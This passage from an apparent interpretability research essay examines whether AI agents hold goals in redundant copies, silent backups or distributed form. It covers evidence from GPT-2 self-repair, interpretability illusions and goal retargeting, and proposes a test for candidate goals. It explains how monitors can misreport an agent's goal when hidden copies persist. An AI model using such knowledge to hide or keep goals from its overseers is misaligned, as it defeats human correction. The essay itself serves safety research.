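The argument is weakest where it moves from language models' predictions to agents' goals. Nearly all measurements of self-repair concern the score of one token, and the little evidence about earlier steps in the computation, where a goal would presumably act, suggests less repair. Iterative inference, one of the main explanations for backups, also fits goals rather poorly. Several layers might each improve the prediction of the next token, but it is less obvious why each would compute the agent's goal.

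Partial compensation can also matter more when an agent pursues a goal over many actions. Suppose an agent stands in a long corridor with its old goal ten squares to the left, and after an edit it steps left 55% of the time and right 45%. The old goal has almost no influence on any single move, and the chance of ten steps to the left in a row is only 0.25%. But the agent drifts left by a tenth of a square per move, so on average it reaches the old goal after 100 moves. Given enough time, a remnant of the old goal that looks negligible in a single-token experiment can determine where the agent ends up.

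Agents also observe their surroundings again at every step, so they can return to a goal without having stored it twice, much as the Sokoban agent returned to a simpler route. An agent's persistence is therefore weaker evidence of internal redundancy than a language model's recovery within one forward pass. The results on language models are a good reason to test agents for redundant goals, but we can't infer from them how common such goals are.

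### One source behind several backups

An agent's primary component and its backups may all depend on the same earlier signal, as both components of the toy network with a silent backup depend on x. A researcher who traced their inputs backwards might then find a single variable that controls them all.

The naming task offers a real example. The name movers in GPT-2 small depend on a signal about which name to avoid. Four S-inhibition heads supply it, mainly by indicating whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, searched the residual stream at the last word, just before the name movers' layers, for one direction that carries this signal. When they copied the activity along that direction from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order, the model chose the wrong name 74.8% of the time. A similar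 direction, calculated only from what the three main name movers respond to, produced the wrong name 45.1% of the time. Makelov and colleagues suspect that the first direction worked better because it also affected other heads, such as the backup name movers.

However, the earlier stages can be redundant too. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, looked for the same position signal one step further back, in the twelve heads of the ninth layer. They measured how often copying a direction changed the answer as expected:

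| Where they copied one direction | Answers changed as expected |
|---|---|
| Any single head | 0% |
| The two most important heads together | Under 20% |
| The output of the layer's attention | About 48% |
| The residual stream after the layer | About 70% |

The signal is a single variable in the residual stream, but many heads contribute to it. Editing the stream at that point works, while editing one head does almost nothing. The heads look more like parts of a spread-out signal than spare copies, since none was enough alone. Earlier in the network, the duplicate token heads and the induction heads both signal the repetition, which is closer to true redundancy.

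Tracing backwards has another limit when researchers are looking for a goal. If they go back far enough, they always reach a single source, the input, such as the picture of the cheese or the instruction in the prompt. But the agent's attraction to cheese may lie in the parameters, and then there is no earlier variable to find.

### Five arrangements

Suppose researchers have found activity that seems to encode an agent's goal. That activity could be:

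- one of several parallel copies of the same goal
- the primary source of a goal that also has a silent backup
- one of several goals, each active in different contexts
- one piece of a goal that is spread over many parts, with no complete copy anywhere
- a by-product that researchers can read but that doesn't affect what the agent does

The table lists the result we would expect from each intervention. "The others" means any copies, backups, rival goals or further pieces in the network.

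| Arrangement | Remove the located activity | Remove it and the others | Remove it and freeze the others | Retarget it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel copies | Old goal remains | Goal lost | Old goal remains | Partly works, since the other copies still hold the old goal |
| Silent backup | Old goal remains | Goal lost | Goal lost | Works unless the edit activates the backup |
| Different goals in different contexts | Another goal may take over | All these goals lost | Goal lost and no other takes over | Works only where this goal is active |
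| Spread-out goal | Goal slightly weaker | Goal lost gradually as more parts go | Goal slightly weaker | Little effect unless the edit covers many parts |
| By-product | No change | No more damage than removing the others alone | No change | No change |

Removing the located activity alone gives the same result whether that activity is one of several parallel copies, a goal with a silent backup, or a by-product. Joint ablation distinguishes the by-product from the other two, and freezing distinguishes the backup from the copies. These distinctions will be less clear in real networks, because freezing misses any backup whose own activity stays the same, and one network can combine several arrangements. Mini and colleagues describe the maze agent's goal representations as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable", and the agent also has a competing goal of reaching the corner.

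If a goal has a silent backup, the effect of retargeting the primary copy should depend on what activates the backup. If the backup activates only when the primary carries no goal at all, it will stay silent when the primary is given a new goal. It will compete with the new goal if it activates whenever the primary stops carrying the old one. Deleting the goal would activate the backup in either case, so a developer who plans to retarget an agent has to test retargeting itself.

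The arrangements also differ in what they allow a developer to do:

| Arrangement | Reading the goal | Changing the goal | Removing the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel copies | One copy is enough while the copies agree | Every copy needs the edit | Every copy has to go |
| Silent backup | The primary is enough while it works | One edit may be enough | Removing the primary activates the backup |
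| Different goals in different contexts | Informative only where this goal is active | Each goal needs its own edit | The other goals remain |
| Spread-out goal | Needs a probe that covers many parts | Needs a broad edit or retraining | Likely to damage other abilities |
| By-product | Often accurate, but may stop matching the real goal | Impossible from here | Impossible from here |

Monitoring is therefore much easier than deletion, because it requires finding only one accurate copy of the goal rather than all of them. But monitoring works only while the copies agree. If a developer edits the copy that the monitor reads, the monitor will report the new goal while the remaining copies may still be steering the agent towards the old one.

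#### Readable but hard to steer

An experiment with a language-model agent shows that a by-product can be hard to recognise. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square on a text grid. Using activations from up to twelve of the model's most recent reasoning tokens, a probe could predict fairly well how firmly the model preferred one move over the others. The probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning.

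Steering from the same place mostly failed. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing all the activity at those tokens with activity from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

Changing the written reasoning worked much better. When Okcu and colleagues combined the grid from one decision with partial reasoning from another, the model gave the move that matched the reasoning a probability of 60 to 67%, and the move that matched the grid 13 to 17%. They also added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched every time when the move it would otherwise have made had a probability below 70%, but only 62.5% of the time when that probability was 95% or more.

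This is consistent with the signal being a readable by-product, but also with other explanations. The probe measured how firmly the model had decided, not which move it preferred, so there was no strong reason to expect that editing activations there would change the move. The edits also left the earlier reasoning in place, where the model could still use it. Okcu and colleagues say the failed edits don't rule out that the model uses the information.

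### When steering works by another route

Successful steering can mislead too. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden values:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, y = 2h₂ + h₃

Only h₃ carries the signal. The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but changing it would change the output.

In a run with x = 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and in a run with x = 5, they are (5, 0, 5). If we patch activity from the second run into the first only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, the sum h₁ + h₂ has to rise from 1 to 5, so the patch adds 2 to each. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network would give for x = 5, but h₃ still has its old value. The patch used the variation in h₁, which the output ignores, to activate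 h₂, which the network otherwise never uses.

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and report a real case in GPT-2 small. An MLP layer lies between the heads that write the position signal and the name movers that read it, and earlier work had found that this layer contributes little to the naming task. They searched the layer's neurons for a direction that would change the answer when patched, and compared it with the direction they found in the residual stream. The table shows how far each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

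| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that the next stage reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activity at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches work. In the MLP layer, removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output eliminates most of the patch's effect, and patching the whole layer makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. Such directions are easy to find because the layer has 3,072 neurons but only 768 output dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activity don't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

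They acknowledge another interpretation, in which the layer contains two signals about the names that normally cancel out. This is plausible, because components in language models commonly cancel each other out. But the result with random weights makes this interpretation less likely, since a layer with random weights has learned nothing about names.

#### The reply

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue mainly that a genuine explanation can fail the check that separates the rows of the table above. In the tiny network, the output depends only on activity along the direction (0, 2, 1), and the part of the h₃ direction that lies along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch with this shorter vector, the output reaches 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction that carries the signal fails the check.

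This failure depends on leaving the vector short. If we rescale it to unit length, which Wu and colleagues say the original code does, the output is 5 and the h₃ direction passes. Rescaling therefore removes the failure, although they say it would make it worse. But the illusory direction also passes, because a full-length patch along the only direction that the output reads always changes the output completely. Without rescaling, the illusory direction reaches 2.6 and does better than the genuine one. So Wu and colleagues are right that the check doesn't work in this network, though not quite for the reason they give. The check should be more informative in the real MLP layer, where later components read hundreds of directions.

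Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that halving the logit difference is a large effect for one component, because several components usually contribute to the same signal. In a further experiment, Makelov's group fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that a direction could pass this test by forcing one particular answer.

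Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as interesting evidence of latent structure in the network. That may be a better description, but it doesn't make steering a valid test of control. If an edit can act through a route that the network doesn't normally use, its success doesn't show what was controlling the network before. A developer who only wants to redirect an agent might accept such a route, but *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that edits which activate these hidden pathways can also set up changes in behaviour that stay dormant at first.

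#### Many places to steer from

Steering can also work when applied to parts of a model with no special connection to the behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model answer questions more truthfully. An earlier method had used probes to pick 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and added fixed vectors to their outputs. With that method, steering the chosen heads worked far better than steering random ones, which seems to show that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

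Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for a given set of heads. The best edits to the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention layers throughout the model, but the best edits to 16 random heads often did too. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these were as effective as the larger sets, and probes had rated none of the five highly.

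The training that produced the edits used pairs of truthful and untruthful answers, so an edit could have added information through the head rather than changing information already stored there. The results therefore don't show that the model stores truthfulness in five or more places. A similar experiment on an agent might find many places where a new goal can be installed, without showing that any of them held the old one. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) makes the general point that a successful edit to a component doesn't show that editing it was necessary, or the best option.

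### Retargeting the search

One proposal for making AI systems safe depends on finding a part of the system that developers can change to control its goals. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a 2022 post, John Wentworth suggests that developers "Just Retarget the Search". The proposal assumes that a capable AI system contains a general search process, which can look for ways to achieve whatever target it receives, and an internal version of some concept that people would want it to pursue, such as the user's intention. Developers would find both and set the concept as the target.

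If this worked, developers could set the objective directly and would no longer have to worry that training had produced the wrong mesa-objective. Wentworth accepts that they would still have to choose a good target and would probably have to repeat the edit during training, while the search process was still forming. *The pointer resolution problem* adds that the system's version of the target concept may be too fuzzy to point at.

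Wentworth's proposal allows the goal to be in several places, as long as writing a new goal in one place changes what the whole system pursues. Parallel copies would do no harm if they all took their content from that place, as the name movers take theirs from one direction in the residual stream. An inactive backup or a goal that is active only in other contexts would be more dangerous, because the edit might not reach it.

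Commenters on the post raised a difficulty similar to the one posed by a spread-out goal. An efficient search relies on heuristics, shortcuts for judging what is worth considering, and these may suit only one goal. One commenter said that someone could change the chess program Stockfish's aim from winning to having as many pawns as possible, but its shortcuts for recognising a winning move would no longer help. Wentworth replied that many heuristics suit an environment rather than a particular goal. For instance, straight-line distance is useful in a maze whatever the destination.

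Both kinds of heuristic probably exist, and we can't tell from earlier experiments on small agents which would dominate in a capable system. But the difficulty does arise in the Sokoban agent, whose preference for short routes has no stored target that a developer could overwrite.

A system might run the same search many times on smaller problems, which raises the question of which search to retarget. Wentworth would retarget only the outermost search and let the system set its own subgoals. This requires telling a final goal apart from a subgoal. Steering alone can't distinguish them, since the most effective edits to the Sokoban agent changed only its next move.

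### How to test a candidate goal

A convincing test has to check both that the located activity can install a new goal and that nothing else maintains the old one. Five steps would cover most of this:

1. Create a conflict. Leave the old goal in the input and edit the candidate activity to encode a different one. The new values should come from a real run with the new goal, which makes it less likely that the edit will activate a dormant pathway. Copying activity from a run with the same goal should change nothing, and random edits of the same size give a baseline.
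2. Measure how much of the behaviour follows the edit, over whole episodes and not just the next action.
3. Remove the candidate activity and see whether the agent still pursues the old goal. Do this before any retraining, which could rebuild a goal that had really gone.
4. Search for what grew, meaning any component whose removal matters more now than it did before. Freeze those components, then remove them together with the candidate, and repeat until the goal is gone or nothing more grows.
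5. Repeat everything in new contexts, especially ones that separate goals which coincided in training.

For the second step, let B be the share of episodes in which the unedited agent reaches the new goal by chance, E the share after the edit, and T the share when the new goal really is in the input in place of the old one. Then

share of control = (E − B) / (T − B)

If these are 10%, 55% and 85%, the edit has 45/75 = 60% of the effect of changing the real goal. The comparison with T matters because an agent that often fails to reach its goal shouldn't count as resisting the edit. Mini and colleagues made a similar comparison using real cheese.

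An edit may also fail only because it comes too late. Okcu and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-20B's next move was usually settled about halfway through its reasoning.

Researchers would use conditional co-ablation to look for components that became more important after they removed part of the agent's network. But the removal may also lead the agent to walk somewhere else and receive different inputs, which could by itself make components more important. The first comparison should therefore use the same fixed set of situations before and after the removal. Where the two goals call for different actions, it can also measure how much more each component supports the old goal's action than the other goal's. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that a similar comparison between the right and wrong names in GPT-2 small raised the AUC for the listed backups from 0.941 to 0.971, though it had an advantage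 because Wang's group had found those backups in much the same way.

Testing a model in new contexts can reveal goals that the first four steps miss. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B grids with two equally short routes to the goal square, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without the key. A test that only moved the goal square would not detect this attraction to the key.

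If editing a candidate component doesn't change the agent's goal, this doesn't show that the component has a backup. The edit might have come too late or used the wrong values, or the component's activity might be a by-product. It would be much better evidence of redundancy if the old goal survived the candidate's removal and disappeared only when other components were removed too, provided that the agent could still move around and pursue other things afterwards.

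A pass would show that the candidate was enough to install a new goal in the tested contexts, and that the search found nothing else maintaining the old one. It would not show that the candidate is the agent's objective in Hubinger's sense, since activity that encodes only the location of the cheese could pass every step. It also would not rule out a backup that responds only to an untested combination of removals. If the old goal returned in none of 100 tested contexts, it could still return in up to about 3% of similar contexts, at 95% confidence. The result would give no such limit for contexts unlike those tested, such as the first maze with a blue door.
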